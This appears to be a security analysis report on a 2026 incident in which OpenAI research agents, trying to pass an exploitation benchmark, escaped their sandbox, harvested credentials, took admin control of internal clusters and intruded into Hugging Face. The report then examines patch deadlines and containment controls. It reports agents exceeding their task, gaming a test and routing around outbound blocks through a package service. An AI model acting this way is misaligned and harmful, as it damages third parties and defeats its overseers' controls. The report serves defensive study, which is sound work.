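Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its role five days later. For about a month, Hugging Face's public account was more detailed than OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI added a seven-point update to its blog post when Hugging Face published a 23-page technical history, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). OpenAI published its full report on 26 August.

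Hugging Face and OpenAI worked largely from different evidence. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs on an outside code-testing system that the agents had taken over, and matched them against its own records. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's description of this method. OpenAI had its own network records and the agents' transcripts.

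The main steps are the same in all the accounts. Agents got into a machine that processed customers' datasets, took full control of it, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. OpenAI calculated that the agents went from running their first command on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

The two companies' dates are also consistent. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that OpenAI recorded the first disclosure of Hugging Face's internal data at 04:38 on 11 July, and that the last action in Hugging Face's records was at 14:14 on 13 July, after its security team cut off network access. That is about 58 hours, close to the two and a half days that Hugging Face said the agents spent inside. Hugging Face's records start on 9 July because they include the earlier activity on the outside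 system.

The best evidence that both companies were describing the same attack is the overlap in their findings. On 20 July, OpenAI warned Hugging Face about credentials it had found among the agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its own investigation.

A little evidence comes from outside OpenAI. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes how a threat-monitoring service automatically catalogued 544 files that agents had stored in two public repositories, and retrieved 510 of them. The upload times span eight and a half hours on 11 and 12 July, when the agents were extending their access. The files cover only a small part of the campaign and do not show what happened inside OpenAI.

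Wijk and colleagues had much better access. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the messages agents had left on Artifactory. They found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, and that roughly 95% of these ran the research model and 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. They also confirmed that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory in late June and again towards 13 July.

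The reviewers were slightly more cautious than OpenAI about the attempt to swap a trusted container image. OpenAI confirmed that the swap in the cache had succeeded but found no sign that any job had run the altered image. The reviewers thought agents had loaded altered programs into the cache but never saw Artifactory deliver one in place of the original. These findings are compatible, but the accounts differ more on motive. Both companies thought the agents were after the test's solutions, whereas the reviewers thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked.

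The review had important limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact anything that was not public, though the reviewers said it had removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. Nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. There was so much that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of it, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them. Their remit excluded the extent of the break-in, the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's planned repairs, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

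OpenAI is therefore the only source for much of the repair record, including the advice of 27 June, the fixes of 5 and 6 July, all the events of 19 July, the rebuild, and the statement that the incident did not affect customer data. JFrog's updates independently support the existence of the flaws. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, although CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. The account is unflattering enough that OpenAI seems unlikely to have invented it, but outsiders could not easily tell if something had been left out.

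### Whether the agents reached model weights

None of these sources reports that agents reached or copied OpenAI's model weights, but OpenAI did not explicitly rule it out. Its report mentions weights only when describing the clean-up. By 23 July, OpenAI had locked down the weights of the research model and related models, and six days later it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and started replacing the encryption keys.

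These steps confirm that copies of the checkpoints had been stored in ordinary research locations. The steps would also make sense for a model that had just attacked another company, even if its weights had been safe throughout. OpenAI did not say whether the agents could have reached those locations, or whether any of the 956 secrets would have given access to them. In 2024 OpenAI said that access to weight storage required approval from several people, so control of one cluster may not have been enough to reach the weights.

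The agents were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of seeking model weights, so the lack of a reported theft is weak evidence that the weight store would have kept out an intruder who wanted them.

### How far the case generalises

The test conditions made an attack much more likely than it would be in ordinary use. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and gave some agents very large budgets. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the production version of its coding software and instructions reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure to less than 1% of the earlier rate.

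This affects how often such attacks will occur, but it is little evidence of whether the defences would stop one. An attacker with a stolen researcher account does not receive OpenAI's instructions to behave well, and the shared credential would have been just as useful to them.

The agents started inside the environment, and their job was to run attack code. An outside intruder would first have to get in, and few organizations could keep hundreds of capable attackers working at once for days. OpenAI expects criminals to use groups of agents this way soon. But the agents were careless about being noticed. They set off an alarm on 27 June and crashed the service they depended on a week later. A quieter intruder with the same administrator rights might have kept those rights for much longer than nine days.

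Some details may be particular to OpenAI. For example, the chain that JFrog described should not have worked against another company running Artifactory with its default settings. The classes of weakness are more common. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concluded that once the agents could run code, they advanced mainly by using exposed service credentials, and that they used familiar techniques at a new speed. CISA's red teams spread through ordinary organisations in much the same way.

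Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). That may well be true of agents escaping from tests, where changing the models' behaviour can also help, but developers have only security controls to keep out human thieves.

OpenAI took eight days from the first June alert to shut down the compromised service, but outsiders cannot tell whether that is unusually slow without records from other developers. Anthropic has described its models breaking into other companies' systems during evaluations, but it has not published an account of an intruder's progress through its own research cluster with the date of each repair. Most developers have published nothing similar. METR has also argued that a full investigation would require outsiders to run the models involved,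 according to The Decoder, and its reviewers could not run the research model.

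## What remediation deadlines can and cannot guarantee

In July 2026, OpenAI found an unauthorised administrator account on its package service and blocked the flaw behind the account within about two days. By then, agents had been using the flaw for more than a week, but the repair would still have met a seven-day deadline counted from discovery.

A remediation deadline is the time an organisation allows for repairing a vulnerability after a defined starting event. It gives a team a date to work towards and lets managers see which repairs are late. But a deadline is only an instruction, so some machines may still have the flaw after it passes. It also does not count the time the flaw was open before the starting event.

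### When the clock starts

Suppose a company allows 14 days to repair a serious flaw. The vendor publishes the flaw and its fix on day 0, the company's scanner finds the flaw on day 3, and somebody opens a repair ticket on day 6. CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue on day 54, as it did with CVE-2026-53362, the kernel flaw that agents used at OpenAI.

| Starting event | Clock starts | Deadline |
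|---|---|---|
| Publication | Day 0 | Day 14 |
| Detection | Day 3 | Day 17 |
| Repair ticket | Day 6 | Day 20 |
| KEV listing | Day 54 | Day 68 |

The agents used the kernel flaw on day 15, so only the first deadline would have passed in time.

Remediation deadlines are strictest when counted from publication, which makes sense for a flaw with a fix because attackers can study the fix as soon as it is public. If deadlines are counted from detection, a company that scans less often gets later ones. If they are counted from when the ticket is opened, the company can also exclude the time it spent finding out who owns the machine.

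The company also has to define "repaired". An engineer might close the ticket after updating the container template, even though hundreds of containers started from the old template are still running. A stricter rule would keep the ticket open until a rescan finds no vulnerable copy.

### The US government's directive

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive issued on 10 June, is the most detailed public set of deadlines. It replaced two older directives. The one from 2021 gave agencies two weeks to repair most flaws in the KEV catalogue and six months to repair older flaws, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026).

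The new directive sets the deadline by four criteria: whether people on the internet can reach the vulnerable machine, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether an attacker could automate every step of exploiting it, and whether success would give total or only partial control of the machine. CISA determines the last three, and each agency has to determine the first for its own machines.

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the deadline for all 16 combinations of answers.

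| | Total control, in KEV | Total control, not in KEV | Partial control, in KEV | Partial control, not in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed and automatable | 3 days and triage | 3 days | 3 days | 14 days |
| Exposed only | 3 days and triage | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Automatable only | 3 days and triage | 60 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Neither | 14 days | Next upgrade | 14 days | Next upgrade |

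Any three of the four risk factors lead to a three-day deadline. "Next upgrade" means the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which could be many months away. "Triage" means the agency must also check whether somebody has already broken into the machine. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, CISA recommends that analysts doing this check preserve evidence within the first day, look for lateral movement and other signs of an intruder on the second, and finish a report by the end of the third.

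The deadline is counted in calendar days from when CISA lists the flaw or an agency finds it on a machine, whichever comes first (ENKVA's *CISA's BOD 26-04 rewrites the KEV patch clock* (2026)). The count starts even if no fix is available, as the Linux company CIQ pointed out in *Three days to remediate*. For newly listed flaws, CISA has been publishing due dates counted from the listing. For example, it listed a flaw in Oracle's PeopleSoft software on 12 June with a due date of 15 June.

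Agencies must meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026, 180 days after CISA issued the directive, but CISA has been setting short deadlines since June. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on Tuesday 27 October, reports one for flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

CISA expects agencies to make time for urgent repairs by postponing others. At one large agency CISA analysed, only 1% of vulnerabilities had to be fixed within three days, while about 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

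The directive binds US federal civilian agencies but not AI developers, and it excludes national security systems. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, is extending similar rules to those services from 7 December, with a grace period until March 2027. An AI developer that sells a certified service would have to follow the rules for that service, but probably not for a separate research cluster.

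CISA (2026) recommends the approach to any organisation. The law firm Wiley Rein called the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), and warned that people might mistake them for a schedule everyone should follow.

### A research node under the directive

CERT/CC's definition of exposure covers only access over public networks, so a research node that nobody can reach from the internet does not count as exposed, even if it spends all day running code that a model has just written.

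This makes a large difference for CVE-2026-53362. CISA judged that the flaw gives total control and that attackers could not automate its use. Until CISA listed it in KEV, the bottom row of the table would have applied, and a federal agency with the same kind of node could have left the flaw open until its next upgrade. The agency would have been fully compliant on the day the agents took over OpenAI's machine. After the listing on 27 August, it would have had until 10 September. (Tenable's summary states that every KEV flaw that gives total control has a three-day deadline, but the table allows 14 days in this case.)

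CISA gave agencies less time for a similar flaw in June. According to ENKVA, it set a three-day deadline for a flaw in a LiteSpeed plugin that let anyone with an account on a shared web server take over the whole server. The danger is much the same on a shared research node, where many people also run programs, but the web server faces the internet and the node does not. In August, CISA listed another flaw that required local access, with a CVE number from 2015, and gave agencies two weeks to fix it, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026).

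CISA chose to concentrate on machines at the edge of the network because intruders already inside tend to use valid credentials and poor configurations more than software flaws, according to a CISA passage quoted in Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026). It recommended countering both with stricter settings, network segmentation and stronger sign-in methods. Its claim about intruders fits the evidence from red-team exercises, but it is a generalisation about ordinary networks, and nodes that run untrusted code are an exception.

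Kevin Greene of BeyondTrust, which sells tools for managing privileges, thought the directive too narrow. He told SecurityWeek, in *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, that its ratings reflect the damage one flaw does to one component, but not whether the component lies on a path to powerful accounts. CISA would probably agree that such paths matter, since it recommended other measures against them. But an agency could meet every deadline in the directive without removing any excessive permissions.

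An AI developer could adapt the table by treating any machine that runs unreviewed code as exposed. CVE-2026-53362 would then have had a 14-day deadline even before its KEV listing. Counting from publication on 4 July, that deadline would have been 18 July, one day before the agents used the flaw. FedRAMP also requires providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless the providers have evidence otherwise. Had the developer also applied this rule, the deadline would have been 7 July.

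These changes would give many other kernel flaws the same short deadline. This would add less work than it seems, because one kernel update includes all the fixes up to that version. The main burden is restarting every node after each update.

Owners would also need to assess many flaws themselves. According to its directive, CISA publishes its three answers for every CVE, but Garrity put the coverage at 45.8% in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*. His employer, VulnCheck, sells assessments that fill the gap. CISA's assessment of the kernel flaw arrived on 28 August, too late for anyone setting a deadline in July.

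### How quickly organisations repair flaws

Most organisations would miss these deadlines by a wide margin. Verizon's 2026 report found that more than 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of their KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop. They had fixed another 58% on some machines but not others, and had left 16% alone (Blizine, 2026).

The median time to a full repair rose from 32 to 43 days. Organisations fully repaired only about a quarter of KEV flaws, so this can't be the median for all of them. If it covers only the finished repairs, the typical flaw stays open longer than 43 days.

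The workload has also grown. The median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to repair, up from 11 a year earlier, according to CISO Platform. Security Point Break reported that organisations proactively fixed 63.7 million instances of flaws of all kinds in 2025, about 30% more than in the previous year. But the total number of instances rose by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million, so the share they fixed fell from about 17% to 12%. These totals cover many organisations and do not show how much any one team could repair, but they suggest that the number of flaws is growing faster than the capacity to repair them.

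CPO Magazine noted that these figures predate the AI developments of 2026. They also cover organisations in general. A well-funded AI developer may do better, though none has published comparable figures.

### How quickly attackers use them

The time from disclosure to exploitation varies so much that an average would be a poor basis for a deadline. Tenable warns that exploitation can begin within hours. Attackers were using the PeopleSoft flaw before Oracle released its fix on 10 June. At OpenAI, the time from disclosure to exploitation was 15 days. Some flaws remain useful to attackers for years, such as the 2015 flaw that CISA listed in August.

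KEV listings add another delay. According to ENKVA, attackers were exploiting the LiteSpeed flaw in May, but CISA did not list it until 15 June. An organisation that waited for the listing and then met the three-day deadline would have been open to attack for at least 18 days after exploitation began.

Attackers are probably getting faster at exploiting vulnerabilities. In its directive, CISA cites AI as a reason for the shorter deadlines, because models could help attackers exploit a flaw sooner after its fix is released. A published fix shows which lines of code were wrong, and a model can help turn that information into an exploit. This threatens organisations that patch slowly but poses little risk to those that patch on the first day.

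### Half-lives and backlogs

Repairs tend to go quickly at first and then slow down, because teams fix the easy machines first. A simple way to model this is with a half-life, the time it takes to repair half of the machines that are still open. With a half-life of 14 days, the share still open after *t* days is:

0.5^(t/14)

For a cluster of 2,000 nodes, that gives:

| Days since the start | Share still open | Nodes still open |
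|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 1,724 |
| 15 | 48% | 952 |
| 30 | 23% | 453 |
| 60 | 5% | 103 |
| 90 | 1% | 23 |

A team working at this pace could truthfully report that it patches half its nodes within two weeks, yet an intruder who arrived on day 15 would still find the flaw on almost half of them. To patch 99% of the nodes within CISA's three days, the team would have to patch half of the remaining nodes about every 11 hours, which is practical only if software installs the updates and restarts the nodes.

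Even 99% leaves 20 nodes open. Suppose an intruder has a researcher's login and runs 50 jobs, each of which the scheduler places on a random node. The chance that at least one lands on an unpatched node is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

With 200 jobs it is 87%. The last 20 nodes are also unlikely to be a random sample. They may be the ones somebody was afraid to restart, perhaps because they were running an important job.

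The model covers one flaw, but new ones arrive every day. Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, gives the average number open at any moment:

average number open = arrivals per day × average days open

If 21 new CVEs a day apply to the cluster and each stays open for an average of 14 days, about 290 are open at any moment (21 × 14 = 294). The 21 is invented but plausible. Abdullahi's count of 100,000 CVEs by 18 November 2026 averages about 310 a day, so 21 a day would mean that roughly one in fifteen applies to the cluster.

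A team that never missed a 14-day deadline would do better, because it would finish many repairs early. If its repair times were spread evenly between zero and 14 days, they would average seven days, and about 147 flaws would be open at a time. With an average of three days, 63 would be open. Even a team that meets every deadline will have some open flaws as long as new ones keep appearing and repairs take time.

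Little's law applies only if the team keeps up. If 21 flaws arrive each day and the team can repair only 20, the backlog grows by 365 a year. A shorter deadline would not help this team unless it also got more staff, better automation or permission to ignore some flaws. Letting agencies postpone fixing 60% of their vulnerabilities may therefore help urgent repairs as much as the three-day deadline does.

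### Why research organisations take longer

A kernel update takes effect only when the machine restarts, although some distributions can patch certain flaws in a running kernel. Administrators usually stop sending new jobs to a node, wait for the current ones to finish, and then restart it. This works well if jobs last a day, but a training run may occupy the same nodes for three months, much longer than any deadline in CISA's table except "next upgrade".

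A training run can usually be interrupted for updates and resumed from its latest checkpoint, although engineers sometimes say it cannot be interrupted. If a planned restart took an hour every two weeks, the run would lose about 0.3% of its time (1 ÷ 336). For a model that cost $78 million to train, the figure RAND cited for GPT-4, the lost time would be worth around $230,000. That is a lot to pay to fix one flaw with a low exploitation score, but it seems reasonable for fixing every kernel flaw published in the previous two weeks. Restarting thousands of machines can also expose hardware faults, so the restart may take longer than an hour. Teams could reduce the cost by installing updates when a crash has already stopped the run.

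Pinned software causes longer delays. A GPU driver has to match the kernel, and the training framework has to match the driver, so updating one may mean updating and testing all three. Even if the new versions work, they may change results slightly, so a researcher in the middle of a comparison has a good reason to wait. Once the comparison is finished, she has little incentive to return to the update.

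Some services have no owner to accept or refuse an update. If the researcher who built a web page for displaying results moves to another team, the page's repair tickets may go to someone who no longer has access to it. The company needs a rule for these cases, such as shutting down any service without an owner after a month's warning.

When a repair has to wait, the team normally grants an exception. This is sensible, but exceptions accumulate if they never expire. If a team exempts 2% of the 21 flaws that arrive each day, it will have about 153 exempt flaws after a year (21 × 0.02 × 365) and more than 300 after two years, which is more than the ordinary backlog of 290. The team may still report perfect compliance, because exempt flaws no longer have a deadline. If exceptions expired after 60 days, someone would at least have to check whether the original reason still applied.

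Research clusters have an advantage over production systems because no customers are waiting for them. An agency that cannot patch a public website may have to choose between leaving it vulnerable and taking it offline. A developer can often take one research node offline with no effect beyond a longer job queue.

### Exposure time and response time

The contractor incident that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 shows why a deadline's starting event matters. The contractors could reach an unreleased model for about two weeks, but Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it.

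The exposure time, during which somebody could use the route, was two weeks, and the response time, from discovery to containment, was 90 minutes. The response took less than half a percent of the total, so even an instant response would have barely shortened the contractors' access. If Anthropic had discovered the access after one day and then taken the same 90 minutes, it would have cut the exposure by more than 90%.

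A deadline that starts at detection measures only the response. Anthropic did extremely well by that measure, and its speed was valuable because someone who knows the company is closing in may try to do as much as possible before losing access. But customers and regulators would also want to know why the company took two weeks to notice. Repair deadlines don't address that delay, though better logs and alerts might have shortened it.

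A company can also detect an intrusion but be slow to contain it. OpenAI's monitoring detected the agents' activity on 27 June, but the company left the compromised service online for another eight days. A company therefore has to measure both the time to detection and the time from detection to containment, since a good result for one is little evidence of a good result for the other.

### The case for faster patching

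Supporters of short deadlines can cite improvements in automation. In *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA & Comply with CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), the security company Qualys reported more than 40 million automatic patch deployments over the past year, of which customers had to reverse fewer than 0.1%. It argued that organisations should automate updates for laptops and workstations, which account for most of the flaws, and reserve staff time for the servers that need care.

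The figure comes from a company selling the product, and it mostly reflects machines that are easy to update. A 0.1% rate also matters more on a training cluster. If each of 2,000 nodes had a 0.1% chance of a bad update, the chance of at least one bad node would be about 86% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰). A bad update on one laptop affects one employee, but one bad node could stop a training run that needs every node. Updating a small group of nodes first would catch many of these problems, but it takes up a day or two of the time allowed.

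A language model can read a vendor's advisory, find the affected services, propose a change and run the tests. It can also write the fix, which should help most with a developer's own code, because no vendor will release a patch for it. The team that wrote the code may have moved on, while a model can analyze it at any hour. Now that models are finding hundreds of flaws, developers may have to use them for some of the repairs too.

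However, writing the fix is often not the slow part. Linux fixes for CVE-2026-53362 were available on the day of publication, and writing them faster would not have closed the flaw on OpenAI's machine any sooner, because the delay came afterwards. An AI-written patch also needs checking, because it may block the known attack but leave a variant open. In numerical code, it may change the results of experiments without causing a crash, and if nobody notices the problem, the patch will stay in place.

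Officials and practitioners disagree about whether agencies can meet a three-day deadline. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said CISA had considered what agencies could manage and had rejected a 24-hour deadline for that reason, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). Earlier federal deadlines had averaged two to three weeks. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, wrote that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could keep up a three-day pace. Cybersecurity Dive noted that vendors sometimes need more than three days to produce a patch, which could force agencies to disconnect important systems.

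Butera's argument is stronger than Verizon's repair figures suggest, because the three-day deadline covers only about one vulnerability in a hundred. Organisations that take 43 days on average to fix KEV flaws may still be able to fix a few within three days. But Beardsley also expected three-day deadlines to become frequent, and an emergency process that runs every week soon takes time away from ordinary work.

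### What no deadline covers

More fundamentally, a deadline applies only when the organisation knows about both the flaw and the machine it is on. Of the ten weaknesses that agents used in OpenAI's systems, only the kernel flaw definitely had a public record that could have triggered a deadline before the attack.

A deadline can limit only how long a zero-day stays open after a fix appears, which protects against later attackers but not the first one. CISA's forensic triage is a sensible response, because an intruder may have arrived before the patch did. Wiley Rein criticised the directive for not addressing flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them or before a patch exists. The criticism about flaws without a patch is only partly fair, since Qualys notes that agencies may also isolate a machine, reduce the risk in some other way or remove the software.

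A company can set a separate deadline for replacing stolen credentials, but the time allowed is normally counted from when somebody discovers the theft. Replacing every key each month would limit the damage from an undiscovered theft, although a thief who needs only a few hours would still have enough time.

Unknown machines are easy to overlook because they do not appear in the compliance figures. ComplianceHub.Wiki gives the example of a scanner that covers all 4,000 machines in an inventory while the network has 5,200 active addresses. A team that patched every machine on its list would report 100% compliance, although it had covered at most 77% of the addresses. On a research cluster, the missing addresses might include those of the forgotten web page and the notebook that has been running since spring.

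### Promises a developer could keep

An AI developer could still make useful promises about repairs, provided that it chose ones it could measure.

| Promise | Is it realistic? |
|---|---|
| No intruder will find an unpatched flaw | No. New flaws arrive every day, and some are zero-days |
| Every serious flaw will be gone within 14 days | No, unless the inventory is complete and there are no exceptions |
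| Within 14 days of a fix, 99% of known nodes will have it, and the rest will accept no new jobs | Yes, if software manages the updates and training runs allow for restarts |
| Every exception will have an owner and end after 60 days | Yes |
| Staff will start containing a confirmed intrusion within 90 minutes, at any hour | Yes, with enough people on call who have the authority to stop a run |
| Every intrusion will be discovered within a day | No, though regular tests can estimate how often this happens |

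The third promise works because it specifies what happens to the last 20 nodes. The scheduler can enforce it automatically, so nobody has to persuade a researcher to comply on day 15. A node in the middle of a training run could finish its current job, but the developer would have to count the node as late and keep other people's code off it.

Outsiders would need more than the median repair time to check whether a developer meets its remediation deadlines, because the median can be ten days even when one flaw has been open for two years. The age of the oldest open flaw and the number of exceptions renewed more than once would be more revealing. The developer could also publish the difference between its inventory and the addresses active on its network. Publishing these figures would not reveal which machines an attacker should target.

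## Limiting what an intruder can reach while flaws remain open

Some flaws will be open whatever deadlines a developer sets for fixing them, so the developer also needs compensating controls. Each control blocks a step that an intruder needs to take, whichever flaw let them in.

In the chart library story, an intruder used an evaluation job's credential to get from a notebook to the weight store. The table shows where each control would have interfered.

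| Control | Step it blocks | Cost to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger isolation of untrusted code | From the notebook's container to the machine underneath | Slower starts and harder debugging |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Using the stolen credential later, or for other checkpoints | Jobs must renew credentials and may stop if renewal fails |
| Segmentation | Connecting from the notebook's machine to the evaluation service | A request and a wait for each new connection |
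| Two-person approval | Reading the weights through one person's account | Delays, and interruptions for the approver |
| Cap on outbound data | Getting the weights out | Slow transfers to other sites and partners |
| Rebuilding from clean images | Keeping control of a machine | Restarts, and the loss of files saved only on that machine |

### Segmentation

Segmentation divides a network into zones and allows only listed connections between them. If notebooks and evaluation services are in separate zones with no listed connection, an intruder who steals an evaluation credential cannot use it from a notebook.

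The weak points are the services that every zone needs, such as a package mirror. According to OpenAI, during the July intrusion an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet. Outbound controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the package service instead.

An intruder with enough permissions can also change the zones. On 19 July, agents used stolen cloud credentials to create load balancers, which accept incoming traffic and distribute it among servers. The load balancers may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet. Research jobs therefore must not have access to accounts that can change network rules.

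### Credentials that expire

If a credential lasts an hour and an intruder steals it at a random moment, it will work for another 30 minutes on average. Anthropic makes privileged cloud accounts sign in again every hour. It also rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, so an intruder cannot use a stolen token on those resources from their own computer. The location rule would probably do little against an intruder who is already inside an approved location.

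Credentials can also be narrower. The evaluation service in the story could read every checkpoint, although each job needed only one. If each job had its own credential that opened only the checkpoint it needed, an intruder who wanted the company's best model would have to wait until somebody evaluated it.

Short-lived credentials don't help while an intruder still controls the machine, because he can read each new one as it arrives. Every service that issues credentials also has to make them short-lived. On 9 July, OpenAI's package service issued year-long access tokens to agents that had not logged in. After agents stole the service's signing key, expiry dates no longer limited them.

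A training job that runs for three months needs its short-lived credentials renewed automatically, and a fault in the renewal service could stop every job in the cluster. Engineers may want a long-lived backup credential for that emergency, but an intruder who stole it could use it for longer.

### Isolating untrusted code

Containers on the same machine share its kernel, so a flaw such as CVE-2026-53362 can let an intruder in one container reach everyone else's jobs. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. An intruder who takes over that kernel controls only the virtual machine, and needs another flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine to get further.

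OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Anthropic has moved its high-risk cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation and has its unreleased models try to break out. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model broke through its sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. Models had used various misconfigurations, but none of these compromised outside systems. This is reassuring, but Anthropic conducted the search itself, and the monitors could have missed something.

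A virtual machine also needs its own network limits. The agent that controlled the virtual machine at OpenAI could already reach the package service from inside it, so it did not need to break out.

### A second person's approval

Under Anthropic's two-party control, an employee who needs access to model weights signs in with a physical security key and gives a reason. A second person must then approve the request, and the access ends automatically after a limited time. An intruder who has taken over one employee's account still has to deceive the approver.

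In the small cluster from the earlier attack graph example, every route to the weights used an administrator's standing permission, and the total risk was 45%. If a second person had to approve each use of that permission and stopped half of the improper requests, the risk would fall to about 22%. If the approver stopped only one in ten, the risk would be about 40%, roughly the same as after patching both CVEs.

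People who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. In February 2026, Anthropic described this problem among employees who check the commands a coding agent wants to run. It thought these reviews were weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because nearly all the commands are harmless. Most users also approved code changes and simple commands automatically. Requests for model weights should be much rarer, and a developer has good reason to keep them rare.

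Approval also works better for people than for programs. An evaluation service that scores checkpoints all night often runs when no one is awake to approve its requests, so it usually has standing access, which the intruder in the story used. Anthropic said in August that it had reduced the number of both human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, but it did not say how many remain.

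### Slowing data on its way out

A cap on outbound data uses the size of the weights against the thief. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so at one gigabit per second the copy takes:

16 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours

At ten megabits per second, it takes:

16 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 1,600,000 seconds ≈ 18.5 days

The cap gives defenders more time to notice the transfer, but it helps little without good monitoring. If they have a 20% chance each day of spotting the transfer, a thief who needs 4.4 hours escapes notice about 96% of the time, while one who needs 18.5 days does so less than 2% of the time (0.8^18.5 ≈ 0.016). If the daily chance is only 1%, the slower thief still escapes notice 83% of the time.

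The limit on outbound traffic has to apply to the whole cluster. If each machine may send ten megabits per second, an intruder with 100 machines can send a gigabit per second. The intruder may also shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely. At a quarter of its original size, the file would take 4.6 days to send at ten megabits per second. Short-lived credentials don't interrupt the transfer, because the intruder can first copy the file at full speed to a machine they control inside the cluster.

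Moving a finished model to the systems that serve customers would also take the developer 18.5 days, so the developer needs a faster approved route with stricter protection than the others.

Other thefts are too small for a cap to matter.

| Data | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| A 2-terabyte checkpoint | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| A 731-megabyte private dataset, like one that agents copied in July | 6 seconds | 10 minutes |
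| 956 secrets, at an assumed 4 kilobytes each | 0.03 seconds | 3 seconds |

A cap on outbound data doesn't stop a saboteur from altering a checkpoint or its training data, because that requires sending almost nothing out. It also doesn't stop someone from using the model where it is. The Next Web reported that contractors who obtained a key to Anthropic's models used them for work outside their assignments, and that Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip.

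In 2025, Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary outbound limits, which it described as more experimental than its other new controls. Introducing the limits had already forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. It expected to lower the limits over time until an attacker who had compromised much of its network would still find it very difficult to remove the model weights unnoticed, but they were not yet that low. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic claimed only that the limits made large thefts slower and easier to detect.

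Anthropic has not published the rate of its cap or the result of any attempt to beat it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* noted six controls with redacted caveats, and the cap may be one of them.

### Rebuilding from clean images

Reinstalling a machine from a trusted image removes whatever an intruder has installed or changed on it. A developer can do this on a schedule, without waiting for evidence of a break-in. If the developer rebuilds every machine weekly, an intruder who arrives at a random moment keeps access to a machine for three and a half days on average.

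Rebuilding a system brings back any flaws in its original design, so agents soon got out again through OpenAI's rebuilt package service. A rebuild also doesn't revoke credentials the intruder has copied or remove anything the intruder left in shared storage. The image used for the rebuild must come from somewhere the intruder could not alter. Agents had swapped a trusted container image in OpenAI's package cache, so a machine rebuilt from that cache could have installed their version.

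### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they changed

OpenAI's redesign of its research clusters starts from the assumption that any job, service or machine may already be compromised. High-risk jobs cannot reach the internet, either directly or through another service, but they can use a cached copy of web content where a workflow needs it. Other research jobs need case-by-case approval to fetch live pages. Separate network controls at the sandbox and the cluster restrict the high-risk jobs, and further controls are meant to stop a job or a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

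OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these jobs can reach. This change is the most relevant to the July incident, in which a supporting service was the way out. OpenAI said that even if an intruder took over an entire cluster, there should be "minimal, if any, paths outward".

OpenAI is adding sensors to machines and decoys that raise an alarm when somebody touches them. It also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning and actions, though a human intruder would leave no model reasoning to read. Staff called about a serious alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the evaluation that responders allowed to continue on 27 June. OpenAI said that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging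 Face break-in, although it made that judgement after studying the incident.

These are OpenAI's own statements from August. Many of them describe work in progress, and the review by METR and Redwood staff did not cover them.

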